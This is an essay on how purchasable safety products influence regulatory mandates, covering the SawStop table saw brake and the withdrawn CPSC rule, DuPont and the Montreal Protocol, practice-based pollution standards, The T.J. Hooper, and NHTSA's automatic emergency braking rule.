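A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for it. According to ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*, the saw sends a small electrical charge through the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes the signal and sets off the brake. Within milliseconds, an aluminium block slams into the blade, which drops below the table. Gass liked to demonstrate this with a hot dog, which the blade hardly nicked.

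According to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, each activation of the brake tends to destroy the blade, and fitting a new blade and brake cartridge takes about 15 minutes. Wet wood or metal can also trigger the brake, so users can switch it off when cutting them.

Gass first tried to license the invention to the big saw manufacturers. The fullest account is in the Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), an appeal in SawStop's antitrust suit against the manufacturers. It relies on SawStop's allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage. SawStop showed a prototype in August 2000 and asked for about 8% of the wholesale price. Ryobi agreed to an initial 3%, then stopped replying after SawStop asked it to fix an ambiguity in the contract. Black & Decker offered 1% if SawStop would take on certain liability risks.

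The manufacturers worried that if some of them fitted the brake, injured users could sue the others for selling saws without it. SawStop alleged that the manufacturers met in October 2001, agreed that either all of them or none would adopt the technology, and chose none. An appeals court let this boycott claim proceed but ruled against SawStop in 2018. Whether or not they conspired, the manufacturers were right to worry about lawsuits. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), another appeals court upheld a $1.5 million verdict for a man whose Ryobi saw had no such brake.

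In December 2002 Gass asked Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes voluntary standards for tools, to require the brake on all table saws. After that failed, he and several colleagues petitioned the CPSC for a mandate in April 2003. Both requests came before SawStop sold its first saw in 2004.

### The proposed rule

The CPSC took eight years to begin work on a rule, in October 2011. It proposed one in May 2017 and a revised version in November 2023. The CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) proposed limiting the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, moves towards the spinning blade at one metre per second. UL's research had found that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres tend to need more than simple treatment. The CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because the probe lacks an outer layer of skin.

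This was a performance standard whose level was based on medical evidence, and the products could already outperform it. In the CPSC's tests, SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe, and a competing saw from Bosch cut 1.8 to 2.5.

The CPSC estimated that hospital emergency departments treated 26,501 blade injuries in 2017, and it used a statistical model to estimate another 22,675 treated elsewhere, for a total of 49,176. About 9% were amputations. The agency put the cost of a year's injuries at $3.97 billion, 69% of it for pain and suffering, which it valued using jury awards.

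The CPSC's low estimate of what the brake would add to the price of a small saw was SawStop's prediction, and its high estimate came from the Power Tool Institute, the trade group of SawStop's rivals. Both had an interest in the answer. The table gives the resulting costs per saw, which include replacement parts and the loss to people priced out of buying one. The benefits are based on the CPSC's assumption that the brake prevents 90% of the cost of injuries.

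| Type of saw | Share of sales | Benefit over the saw's life | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (small, portable) | 79% | $3,153 | $338–1,210 |
| Contractor | 12% | $5,175 | $531–1,376 |
| Cabinet (large, stationary) | 9% | $11,579 | $576–1,276 |

The CPSC's headline figure was a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion from each year's sales. That total seems to count every injury as prevented, rather than the assumed 90%. Using 90% with the same figures gives a net benefit of about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still large.

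The effect of blade guards is a bigger uncertainty. A voluntary standard had required an improved removable guard since 2010. The CPSC's study of 2017 injuries found that saws without it were about seven times as likely to injure someone. But the national injury count stayed at around 30,000 emergency cases a year while the new guards spread, and the CPSC gave more weight to that trend. If the guards do work, the brake has fewer injuries left to prevent, and the CPSC said only that benefits in that case "would not be strongly negative and could be positive".

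The cost was also high relative to the price of a saw. The cheapest saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more, and the CPSC expected total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. By comparison, electronic stability control had added about $111 to the price of a car.

Commissioner Joseph Mohorovic voted against the mandate proposed in 2017 "precisely because technology is available to consumers," as he explained in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission's Proposed Mandatory Rule* (2017). He argued that everyone can see that a spinning blade is dangerous, so people who buy the cheaper saw have made an informed choice. He added that 92% of the roughly 1,600 comments on the 2011 notice opposed a mandatory rule.

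This argument has some force, because most of the cost the CPSC counted is pain and suffering, which the injured person bears. It is weaker for people who use a saw someone else chose, and for the insurers and employers who pay part of the remaining cost. As with General Motors' airbags in the 1970s, voluntary sales were evidence that most customers wouldn't pay for the device.

### The monopoly objection

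Mohorovic's other argument, which lasted longer, was that the rule might give SawStop a monopoly, because only SawStop could then make a compliant saw without being accused of patent infringement. Bosch's saw used airbag technology to drop the blade without destroying it, which was an improvement in some ways. But after SawStop complained, the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch in January 2017 from importing the saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. The CPSC could set a performance standard but had no power to license patents.

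In February 2024 SawStop (2024) promised to open its key patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day a rule took effect. The patent runs until 2033, according to ENR. But the CPSC had proposed a three-year delay so that manufacturers could redesign their saws and arrange licences, and SawStop could still have sued them over the patent during that time.

SawStop also had more than 100 patents. In May 2024 it sued Felder, an Austrian company, over three patents. The CPSC had named Felder's system as evidence that competing technology existed, although Felder offered it only on a saw that cost more than $25,000. The 2024 *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* recalled that SawStop's chief executive had told the CPSC "We are not a gatekeeper", and concluded from the lawsuit that the company was one. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table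 Saw Rule* pointed to another patent, on using the blade's momentum to retract it, that could block many alternative designs until it expired in 2026.

The objection had support in both parties. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat, and Jeff Duncan, a Republican, introduced a House bill in April 2024 to delay any rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers. The SBA Office of Advocacy complained in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the CPSC's analysis of small businesses lacked information on licence costs. The CPSC had left royalties out of its cost-benefit totals because they only move money from one firm to another. That is standard economics, but a small saw company would still have to pay royalties to its competitor.

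CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) announced the end of the proposal on August 20, and CPSC formally withdrew it on September 29. Feldman was by then acting chairman. Between those dates, Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson (2025) wrote to the White House budget office in support of the decision, describing a sole patent holder "using rulemaking to eliminate competition". He said that recent reporting had revealed who proposed the rule, though CPSC had named SawStop's founders as the petitioners in its own notice. In January 2026, CPSC (2026) listed the withdrawal among Feldman's achievements as "Prevented a would-be table saw monopoly".

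Feldman's agency also said that the rule would have mandated a single patented technology. The text did not require that, because any device that passed the test would have complied. The claim is more reasonable as a prediction about the first few years, given what happened to Bosch. A performance standard gives firms a choice of method only if they can use an alternative without losing a patent case.

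The monopoly objection was getting weaker with time. Some of SawStop's patents had already expired, the momentum patent had about a year left, and companies such as Altendorf were selling saws that use cameras to detect hands. The CPSC continued with the proposal in 2017, when SawStop's legal position was stronger, and dropped it in 2025 under new leadership that was cutting regulations generally. The agency also withdrew rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters in the same notice. The monopoly objection therefore probably gave opponents a good public reason for a decision they would have been inclined to make anyway.

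### Two decades on sale

SawStop's brake is clear evidence against the strong reading of Mawby and Landes's sentence, that a product makes a mandate likely. People could buy the brake from 2004, and it worked. SawStop had given the CPSC data on more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. Big contractors often required saws with this technology. Even so, it had only about 2% of the market by early 2024, according to a New York Times figure quoted by the Daily Dot.

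The weak reading survives. The CPSC had legal authority to propose a rule, and the saws gave it prices and a record of use.

The kind of "policy window" Kingdon describes never opened. Table saws injure one person at a time, at a steady rate, and no single accident made the injuries a national scandal. Gass, the supplier, gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators while seeking a state mandate, but that bill failed, as did one in Illinois.

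It's hard to say which obstacle mattered most. The brake added a lot to the price of a cheap tool, most users opposed the rule, and the brake's supplier was suing competitors. A device with only one of these problems might have done better.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A supplier fits this well, because it gains a lot from a mandate while each buyer loses a little, so it has more reason to lobby. The saw case differs because the losers were also few and organised. The Power Tool Institute's members sold about 80% of American table saws. Table saws probably brought in less than 1% of revenue at the largest firms, but the threat of lawsuits over older saws gave these firms another reason to fight a mandate.

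Steven Salop and David Scheffman's 1983 paper, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explains how a company can gain even from a rule that costs it money. If a rule costs a firm $10 per unit and its competitors $50, the market price may rise by more than $10, leaving the firm better off. The firm doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it sold below cost to drive a competitor out.

SawStop would have paid almost nothing to comply with the rule. Its cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023, while the cheapest ordinary saw cost $139. If the rule had raised the ordinary saw's price to $400, the gap would have shrunk from $761 to $500 without SawStop changing anything. But SawStop would also have lost its main selling point, since every competitor's saw would have had a brake. Royalties could have made up for that, but SawStop's promise to open the key patent would have reduced those royalties. So it isn't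 obvious that SawStop stood to gain much from the final version of the rule, though it clearly did in 2003.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that a rule lasts better when it has both moral supporters and supporters who profit from it. His example is the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American towns. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competition for a day. Politicians can accept the bootleggers' help while justifying the ban with the Baptists' reasons.

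The table saw rule had both Baptists and bootleggers. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) backed the 2023 proposal, and the National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* defended it as neutral between technologies. But the bootleggers in Yandle's story stay in the background, and here the bootlegger had filed the petition. Opponents could talk about SawStop's patents instead of amputations, and at a 2024 hearing commissioners accused SawStop's owner of "rent-seeking", which means using politics to gain income without producing anything more. Yandle's theory isn't a test of whether a rule is good, and preventing amputations would have been just as valuable whoever profited from it.

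The campaign for airbags had more convenient allies in insurers, who wanted the mandate because it would reduce their claims. Insurers didn't sell airbags, so nobody could accuse them of trying to monopolize the market.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

A supplier's interest worked very differently with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), where DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits on them. CFCs, once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to the limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

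DuPont would have to stop selling CFCs, but it also expected to sell the replacement. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that this explains much of DuPont's behaviour, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and any chemical company could make them because the patents had expired in the 1940s (Smith, 1998, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*). International limits were another way to raise rivals' costs, this time worldwide, because they would push customers towards newer chemicals that only a few producers could supply.

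A Greenpeace pamphlet quotes DuPont as still maintaining that the science "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The company did not announce that it would phase out CFCs until March 1988, after the treaty.

Writers disagree about whether CFC replacements or regulation came first. Dialogue Earth gives the case for the replacements. DuPont identified one of them, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". On this view, governments could agree because industry already had something else to sell. Mawby and Landes make a similar argument.

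Dugoua (2021) argues in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that regulation can spur innovation. Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mention CFC substitutes and compared them with counts for chemicals that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone, to account for general growth in chemical research. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500%. The version published in 2025 concludes that the treaty increased innovation, contrary to the common account that substitutes were ready beforehand.

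Both accounts can be largely right, because identifying a chemical is only an early step toward producing it cheaply and safely in bulk. A surge in patents would be expected if companies were turning a known candidate into a product. The surge in scientific articles is harder to explain that way, and suggests that much basic knowledge was missing too. *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, a report in The Scientist from the time, describes a race among small companies as well as giants, set off by the treaty and DuPont's decision.

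DuPont's early work may have been a response to expected regulation. Scientists had raised the alarm about CFCs before 1976, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, describes the amendment as setting a default that compelled regulators to act on ozone even while the science was uncertain. The threat of regulation therefore probably came first, followed by a promising substitute, a treaty, and then most of the research. DuPont, the largest producer, was confident that it would have a product, and this helped governments agree before customers could buy that product in quantity.

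HFC-134a spares the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and the producers' commercial interest did nothing to prevent that harm. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs as well.

### Building the lobby first

If a safety industry is too small to win a mandate, a government could help it grow first. Climate policy researchers call this sequencing. A government starts by providing benefits, such as subsidies for solar and wind power, which bring down costs and create companies and workers who gain from further climate policy. Later, with a stronger coalition behind it, the government can impose costs, such as a price on carbon emissions.

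In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues compared the order in which countries and states adopted policies, and found that most of those with a carbon price had supported renewable energy first. They also report that clean-energy investors in California helped fund the campaign that defeated Proposition 23, a 2010 ballot measure that would have suspended the state's climate law. In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), Pahle and colleagues use California and Germany to show how early policies can reduce obstacles to later ones, including high costs and industry opposition.

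This evidence has the same flaw as a list of products that became mandatory, because it leaves out places that paid subsidies for years and never went further. Places that care about the climate are also likely to adopt both subsidies and carbon prices, and to start with subsidies because they are more popular. Linsenmeier and colleagues (2022) studied the largest emitters more broadly and found that carbon pricing tended to follow a build-up of other climate policies, which fits the theory but doesn't prove that one caused the other. The case studies are better evidence of a causal link because they show companies spending money, but there are few of them.

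Rivals can also undermine a mandate after it passes. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes used interviews and state histories to show how electric utilities and their allies weakened clean-energy laws in several American states before the new industry was strong enough to defend them. Ohio, for example, froze its renewable energy requirement in 2014.

For safety products, this research supports Arbel's plan of rewards first and rules later more than it supports relying on startups alone. Renewable energy subsidies paid for whole industries, with many competing firms and employees in many districts. SawStop was one company with a small market share, and California's independent makers of exhaust devices never sold their devices to the carmakers.

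### When a supplier's support helps

A supplier's support for a mandate helps most when the firms that must comply can also profit from it. DuPont could sell the replacement for its own product, and carmakers were already selling stability control when the government required it. SawStop, by contrast, asked its competitors to pay for a feature they had refused to license. A startup selling to an industry is nearly always in SawStop's position, unless its customers can pass on the cost or use the rule against their own competitors.

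Competition between suppliers matters almost as much. When three or four independent products are on sale, a mandate doesn't favor one supplier, and the price is less likely to jump when buying becomes compulsory. If there is only one product, its supplier can still answer the objection that a mandate would give it a monopoly by committing to license its patents on fixed terms before the agency proposes a rule. SawStop made its offer 21 years after its petition, and it offered to license only one patent, on condition that the rule was adopted. If it had offered its whole portfolio in 2011 at a modest published royalty, opponents would have had to argue mainly about the cost of the brake and people's freedom to do without it, though they might still have won.

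Governments can also require patent owners to license their technology. Section 308 of the Clean Air Act lets a federal court order a patent owner to license a technology on reasonable terms if firms need it to meet certain emissions standards and have no reasonable alternative. The CPSC has no similar power, so it depended on SawStop to license its patents voluntarily.

Finally, the evidence is more convincing when it comes from someone other than the seller, as NHTSA's crash data on stability control did. The CPSC ran its own tests of the saws, but it relied partly on figures from Gass for costs and for how fast hands meet blades. A supplier usually knows its product best and its data may well be right, but opponents can easily dismiss that data once the supplier has asked the government to make everyone buy the product.

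## Requirements set by what firms already do

A new safety product can help bring about a mandate without affecting how strict it is. A regulator can require all firms in an industry to do what the better-run ones already do, which takes no new product. If a much better product is on sale but no firm uses it, the requirement may be the same as it would have been without that product. This is the main objection to Mawby and Landes's argument. Someone who raises it can accept that a product can remove an obstacle and even lead to a law, but rejects the fourth premise, that the government will set the mandate at the level the product makes possible.

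Regulators have good reasons to copy what firms already do. When several firms meet a requirement, the others can hardly call it impossible, and the regulator can find out what it cost. The firms that meet it have little reason to fight it and may welcome it, since only their competitors have to spend money. A requirement based on a supplier's test results has none of these advantages. The objection therefore applies even to careful, honest officials, who might well choose the weaker rule because they want it to survive in court.

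American pollution law uses both practice-based standards, which are set according to what firms already do, and capacity-based standards, which are set according to the best that an available product or method could deliver.

### Good plants and the best plant

In 1972 Congress required factories that discharge waste into rivers and lakes to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available" by July 1977. By July 1983 they had to meet stricter limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable".

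For the first deadline, EPA generally set limits by averaging the performance of the best existing plants in each industry, and it compared the limits' total cost with their benefits. For the second, it could base limits on a single plant or on technology from another industry, and it had to consider cost but did not have to weigh it against benefits. In *Kennecott v. EPA* (1985), the Fourth Circuit described the model for these stricter limits as "the pilot plant which acts as a beacon to show what is possible".

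Even when a law tells an agency to base limits on what firms could do, the agency may still base them on what firms already do. In 1982, EPA set the "best available" limits for oil refineries at the same level as those under the looser "best practicable" standard. It tightened some of them in 1985 after environmentalists sued, then left them largely unchanged for decades.

Congress combined the two approaches in 1990, when it rewrote the law on toxic air pollutants. EPA had previously had to determine a safe level for each pollutant, and in 20 years it had regulated only seven. The new law required it to start from what the cleanest plants were doing. For an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants can be no weaker than the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. EPA may not weaken this minimum, known as the floor, because of cost.

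Suppose an industry has 50 plants, so the best 12% are six plants. These six emit 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 tonnes of a toxic solvent a year, and the other 44 emit 40 tonnes each. The floor is the average of the best six, which is 10 tonnes. If a supplier then starts selling a device that would cut any plant's emissions to 1 tonne, but no plant buys it, the floor stays at 10 tonnes because it depends only on what plants have achieved.

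EPA can go "beyond the floor". By law, it must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking account of cost, energy and other environmental effects, so it could in principle set the limit at 1 tonne. But it would then have to defend a limit that no plant had met, whereas it could defend a 10-tonne limit by pointing to four plants that already complied.

The practice-based method was much faster. By 2004, EPA had issued about 100 standards covering more than 150 kinds of industrial source. It would probably have finished far fewer if it had first had to establish the most that every industry could achieve.

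### Standards copied from elsewhere

New safety agencies often begin by copying existing standards, because they have deadlines and no rules of their own. The first federal car safety standards came mostly from the government's specifications for its own cars. The copying had lasting effects. By 1976 the government had 20 standards for preventing accidents, such as those for brakes, tyres and windscreen wipers. Rothberg judged that they did not go beyond the state of the art, though the truck brake standard arguably did.

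OSHA copied standards on a larger scale. The 1970 Act gave it two years to turn existing federal standards and "national consensus standards" into binding rules without the usual public comment. A consensus standard is one that a private standards body adopts after interested parties, including industry, substantially agree on it. OSHA issued its first batch in May 1971, a month after the Act took effect.

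The batch included trivial rules, such as one requiring toilet seats to be open at the front. It also included exposure limits for about 400 substances, most of them from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. One of these, the original vinyl chloride limit of 500 parts per million, was unsafe, and plants could have met a lower one.

A mandate can even require less than firms already do. In 2022 NHTSA issued a rule on rear guards, the steel bars that keep a car from sliding under a truck trailer in a crash. Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to Secretary Buttigieg Heavy Vehicle AEB Rulemaking* (2024), which several other safety groups also signed, complained that the rule's requirements were "far below industry standards".

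In some cases the law bars an agency from issuing a mandate if industry practice is already good enough. Since 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has had to rely on a voluntary standard instead of a mandatory one whenever the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to comply with it, even if a much safer product is available. The CPSC therefore had to argue that the voluntary standard for blade guards was inadequate before it could require better table saws.

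For most products that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates, an adequate voluntary standard rules out a mandatory one. Congress reversed this in 2008 for cribs, high chairs and other durable products for infants. The CPSC must make the voluntary standards for these products mandatory, or adopt stricter rules if they would reduce the risk further, so the industry's standard is the least the government may require.

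Some AI laws also require other companies to do what leading companies already do. Lawmakers can write such laws without a new product if a few companies already have practices they are willing to copy.

### The tugs without radios

Courts have sometimes rejected industry practice as the measure of what safety requires. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast of the United States when a gale struck, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working radio receiver.

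In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit found two tugs unseaworthy because they lacked radio receivers. By Hand's account, only one company had generally fitted receivers to its tugs. He gave this little weight because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable receiver cost little and worked reliably if the crew looked after it.

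This ruling comes about as close as the law does to Mawby and Landes's claim. Tug owners could buy a device that would have prevented the loss, so a court could hold them liable for not having it, whatever the rest of the industry did. Such rulings can benefit a supplier even without a mandate. For example, a jury's award against the maker of a Ryobi saw that lacked a skin-sensing brake gave other manufacturers a reason to consider buying such a brake.

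But a court acts only after an accident and usually decides only whether one firm was careless. Hand didn't specify how good a tug's radio had to be. The case was also easy in one respect, because a cheap receiver could save a cargo. The same reasoning is much less useful for a device that doubles a product's price.

Richard Epstein, a law professor, defends industry custom in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992). His main argument concerns people who deal with each other by contract. A tug company that takes too few precautions will lose customers or have to charge less, and one that takes too many will have to charge more than the precautions are worth to its customers. Over many voyages, companies should settle near a sensible level of precaution. A judge who sees only the voyage that ended badly is likely to overrate whatever precaution would have prevented the loss.

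Epstein also thinks that Hand misjudged the evidence in what became the most famous case against custom. The trial judge had found that coastal tugs commonly carried receivers, so on Epstein's reading Hand could have reached the same result by relying on custom instead of rejecting it.

The argument is weaker when the people at risk are strangers. A pedestrian has no contract with the driver or the carmaker, and can't pay either of them extra for a car that brakes in time. Epstein accepts that custom deserves less weight in such cases. Customers also need to understand a risk before they can bargain over it, which seems hard when a safety product is new and technical. So custom is probably a decent guide to the precautions a cargo owner wants from a tug, but a poor guide to how well a car should protect people outside it.

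### Automatic emergency braking

In the dispute over automatic emergency braking, a regulator had to choose between requiring what carmakers already did and requiring what they were able to do. These systems use cameras, radar or other sensors to detect an imminent collision, and they brake if the driver does not. They were on sale by 2016 but not yet common. *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (Lowy, 2016) reports that 17 of the 194 most popular models had automatic braking as standard, and another 71 offered it as an option.

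In January 2016 three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA to require automatic braking. Two months later NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, announced a voluntary commitment instead. Twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all cars and light trucks, by September 2022 for most vehicles and by September 2025 for the heaviest.

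The standard they promised to meet was low. Under the terms in IIHS (2016), a car had to slow by at least 10 miles per hour (mph) in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that braked from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the test target would pass. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, one of the petitioners, told Lowy that the agreement would save few if any lives. IIHS estimated that systems at this level would reduce rear-end crashes by 40%. Both claims could be right, because most of the rear-end crashes that a weak system prevents would not have killed anyone.

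NHTSA expected the commitment to make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a regulation could, and it denied the petition in January 2017. According to Justia's *Department of Transportation January 25, 2017* (2017), the agency said it had already encouraged carmakers to install the technology in a way that left room for innovation. Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* reported that former NHTSA head Claybrook thought voluntary standards "protect manufacturers, not consumers".

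The carmakers kept their promise. Insurance Journal reports that all 20 had put automatic braking on at least 95% of their vehicles by late 2023, and the last of them met the target for heavier vehicles in 2026. Congress had ordered a mandate in November 2021. It told NHTSA to set minimum performance standards but let the agency decide how strict they would be.

NHTSA set a much higher standard than the 2016 commitment. Writing the commitment into law would have required hardly any carmaker to change anything. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that the agency went further mainly because the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph, where the commitment required nothing.

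| | 2016 commitment | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test speeds | 12 and 25 mph | Up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver also brakes |
| Result | Slow by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | No contact with the vehicle ahead |
| Pedestrians | Nothing | No contact, in daylight or darkness |
| Highest speed at which the system must work | 25 mph | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Legal force | None | Mandatory |
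| Deadline | 2022, or 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029 for most carmakers |

The gap is larger than the speeds suggest, because a car that stops from 50 mph has to lose about six times as much energy as one that slows from 25 mph to 15. Even so, NHTSA expected most cars to need only better software, and about 5% to need a second sensor. It put the cost at $354 million a year, or less than $25 per vehicle if carmakers sell about 15 million. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries.

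NHTSA also argued that voluntary measures leave gaps. Only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view technology while the agency promoted them through its safety ratings without requiring them. The agency was even less sure that ratings would work for pedestrian braking, because that technology protects pedestrians rather than the car's buyer.

In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking standard. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, told Congress that the standard was "practically impossible with available technology". Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) repeats that claim and adds that the rule was not feasible with "widely used" braking technologies. The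 two claims differ, because a technology can be available before it is widely used. The Alliance preferred Europe's standard, which S&P Global describes as covering speeds of about 12 to 37 mph.

NHTSA rejected most of the petition that November. NHTSA (2024) called the rule technology-forcing and based its benefit estimate on the best-performing vehicle in each test. In the agency's 2023 research, one car that cost less than the average new car avoided contact in all but three tests. Those three were among the five in which the car ahead was braking, and the test car hit the car ahead at about 3 mph or less. In an IIHS test at 43.5 mph with a stationary car ahead, the share of vehicles that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

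The Alliance argued that these tests couldn't support the rule, because carmakers had designed the cars only to meet the 2016 commitment. NHTSA thought the tests did support it, reasoning that if a car could nearly pass a test it wasn't designed for, carmakers could surely build one that passed by 2029. The Sabin Center makes a similar argument about carbon capture plants that captured less than they could because nobody required more. In both cases, performance was low partly because requirements were low, so it is poor evidence of what firms can achieve.

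"Practically impossible" was therefore an exaggeration, but the industry's objection had some merit. No car had passed every run of every test, and NHTSA refused to let a car pass by succeeding in, say, five runs out of seven. A carmaker has to be confident that every car it sells would pass, which is harder than building one car that usually does.

The more serious objection was that cars would brake for no reason. To avoid any contact at high speed, a car has to brake earlier, when a crash is less certain, and the car behind may then hit it. Michigan Public's *Crash prevention technology shows 'huge potential'* (2024) quotes Bozzella predicting that the rule would replace front-end collisions with rear-end ones.

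NHTSA had too little data to estimate how often false braking would happen, so it assumed that the rate would stay the same. This assumption favors the rule, because the more sensitive systems it requires could brake falsely more often. But the Alliance had no data showing an increase either, and the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so false braking would have to cause a great deal of harm to outweigh them.

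Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus, a small carmaker, asked for more flexibility for companies that make very few cars. NHTSA refused, partly because automatic braking systems "are available for purchase". The agency could hold a tiny company to a demanding rule because the company didn't have to invent the technology. This directly supports Mawby and Landes, though a supplier's current system might need improvement to pass the new tests.

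The Alliance sued in January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office. The court put the case on hold that February while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained in the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, 2025 models had still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light.

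In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, who runs a safety group, replied that the 2024 rule had already given carmakers more than five years to comply. She also found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. A week later, IIHS noted in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that many current models perform far above the 2016 level. This doesn't contradict Morrison, since a car can far exceed the commitment and still fail at 62 mph or in the dark.

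The proposal keeps the no-contact requirement, so for now the rule's strictness is still based on what firms are able to do. But NHTSA is asking for comments on whether the rule is practicable and how often cars would brake by mistake, and the answers could give it grounds to relax the rule later.

In the meantime, no federal rule requires automatic braking on new cars, although Congress ordered one in 2021. NHTSA could have required the 2016 level immediately and the higher level later, much as the Clean Water Act set two deadlines. The first step would have affected only the few vehicles still without automatic braking, but it would have given the commitment legal force while carmakers worked toward the higher level.

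### How practice catches up

A defender of Mawby and Landes can reply that practice-based rules still do a lot of good, because they bind the firms that lag behind. The invented industry of 50 plants emits 1,820 tonnes a year. If every plant above the 10-tonne floor cut its emissions to that level, the total would fall to 497 tonnes, a cut of 73%. The new device would cut emissions by 97% if every plant had it, so copying the best plants would achieve about three-quarters of that reduction. This share depends on how far the other plants lag behind the best, and if all 50 were equally bad, copying would achieve nothing.

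This reply is a better argument for mandates based on what firms already do than for the claim that purchasable safety products lead governments to mandate safety. The 73% cut doesn't require a new supplier, since the six cleanest plants had managed without one.

Governments can also tighten a practice-based rule as practice improves. The law on toxic air pollutants requires EPA to review its standards at least every eight years and to take account of new control technology. OSHA had less success when it tried in 1989 to tighten 212 of its exposure limits and add 164 new ones in a single rule. The Eleventh Circuit struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each limit addressed a significant risk and was feasible. Most of the 1971 limits, which OSHA had taken only a month to copy, are still in force.

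The best reply is that a product becomes part of existing practice once leading firms buy it. The table shows what happens to the floor in the 50-plant industry if some of the 44 dirtier plants install the device. The law sets the floor for new plants at the level of the best-controlled similar plant.

| Plants that buy the device | Floor for existing plants (tonnes) | Floor for new plants (tonnes) |
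|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

If six of the 50 plants buy the supplier's device, they set a floor that only that device, or one equally good, can meet. A single customer is enough to set the floor for every new plant. The plants have to buy early, though, because the law excludes from the average some plants that reached very low emissions only shortly before the rule.

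An early customer also has a reason to support the stricter limit, since it has already paid for the device and its competitors have not. A seller with such customers is in a better position than SawStop, because some of the companies asking for the rule would have to comply with it. But those first customers are hard to get while the law doesn't require the device and competitors can do without it.

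Insurers helped solve this problem for automatic braking. IIHS tested cars and published ratings, which gave carmakers a reason to improve systems that already met the 2016 commitment. It added pedestrian tests in 2019 and, in 2024, a higher-speed test with a motorcycle and a truck trailer as targets. David Aylor, who runs such tests at IIHS, told Michigan Public that many systems now earned the top rating, up from only a handful a few years earlier.

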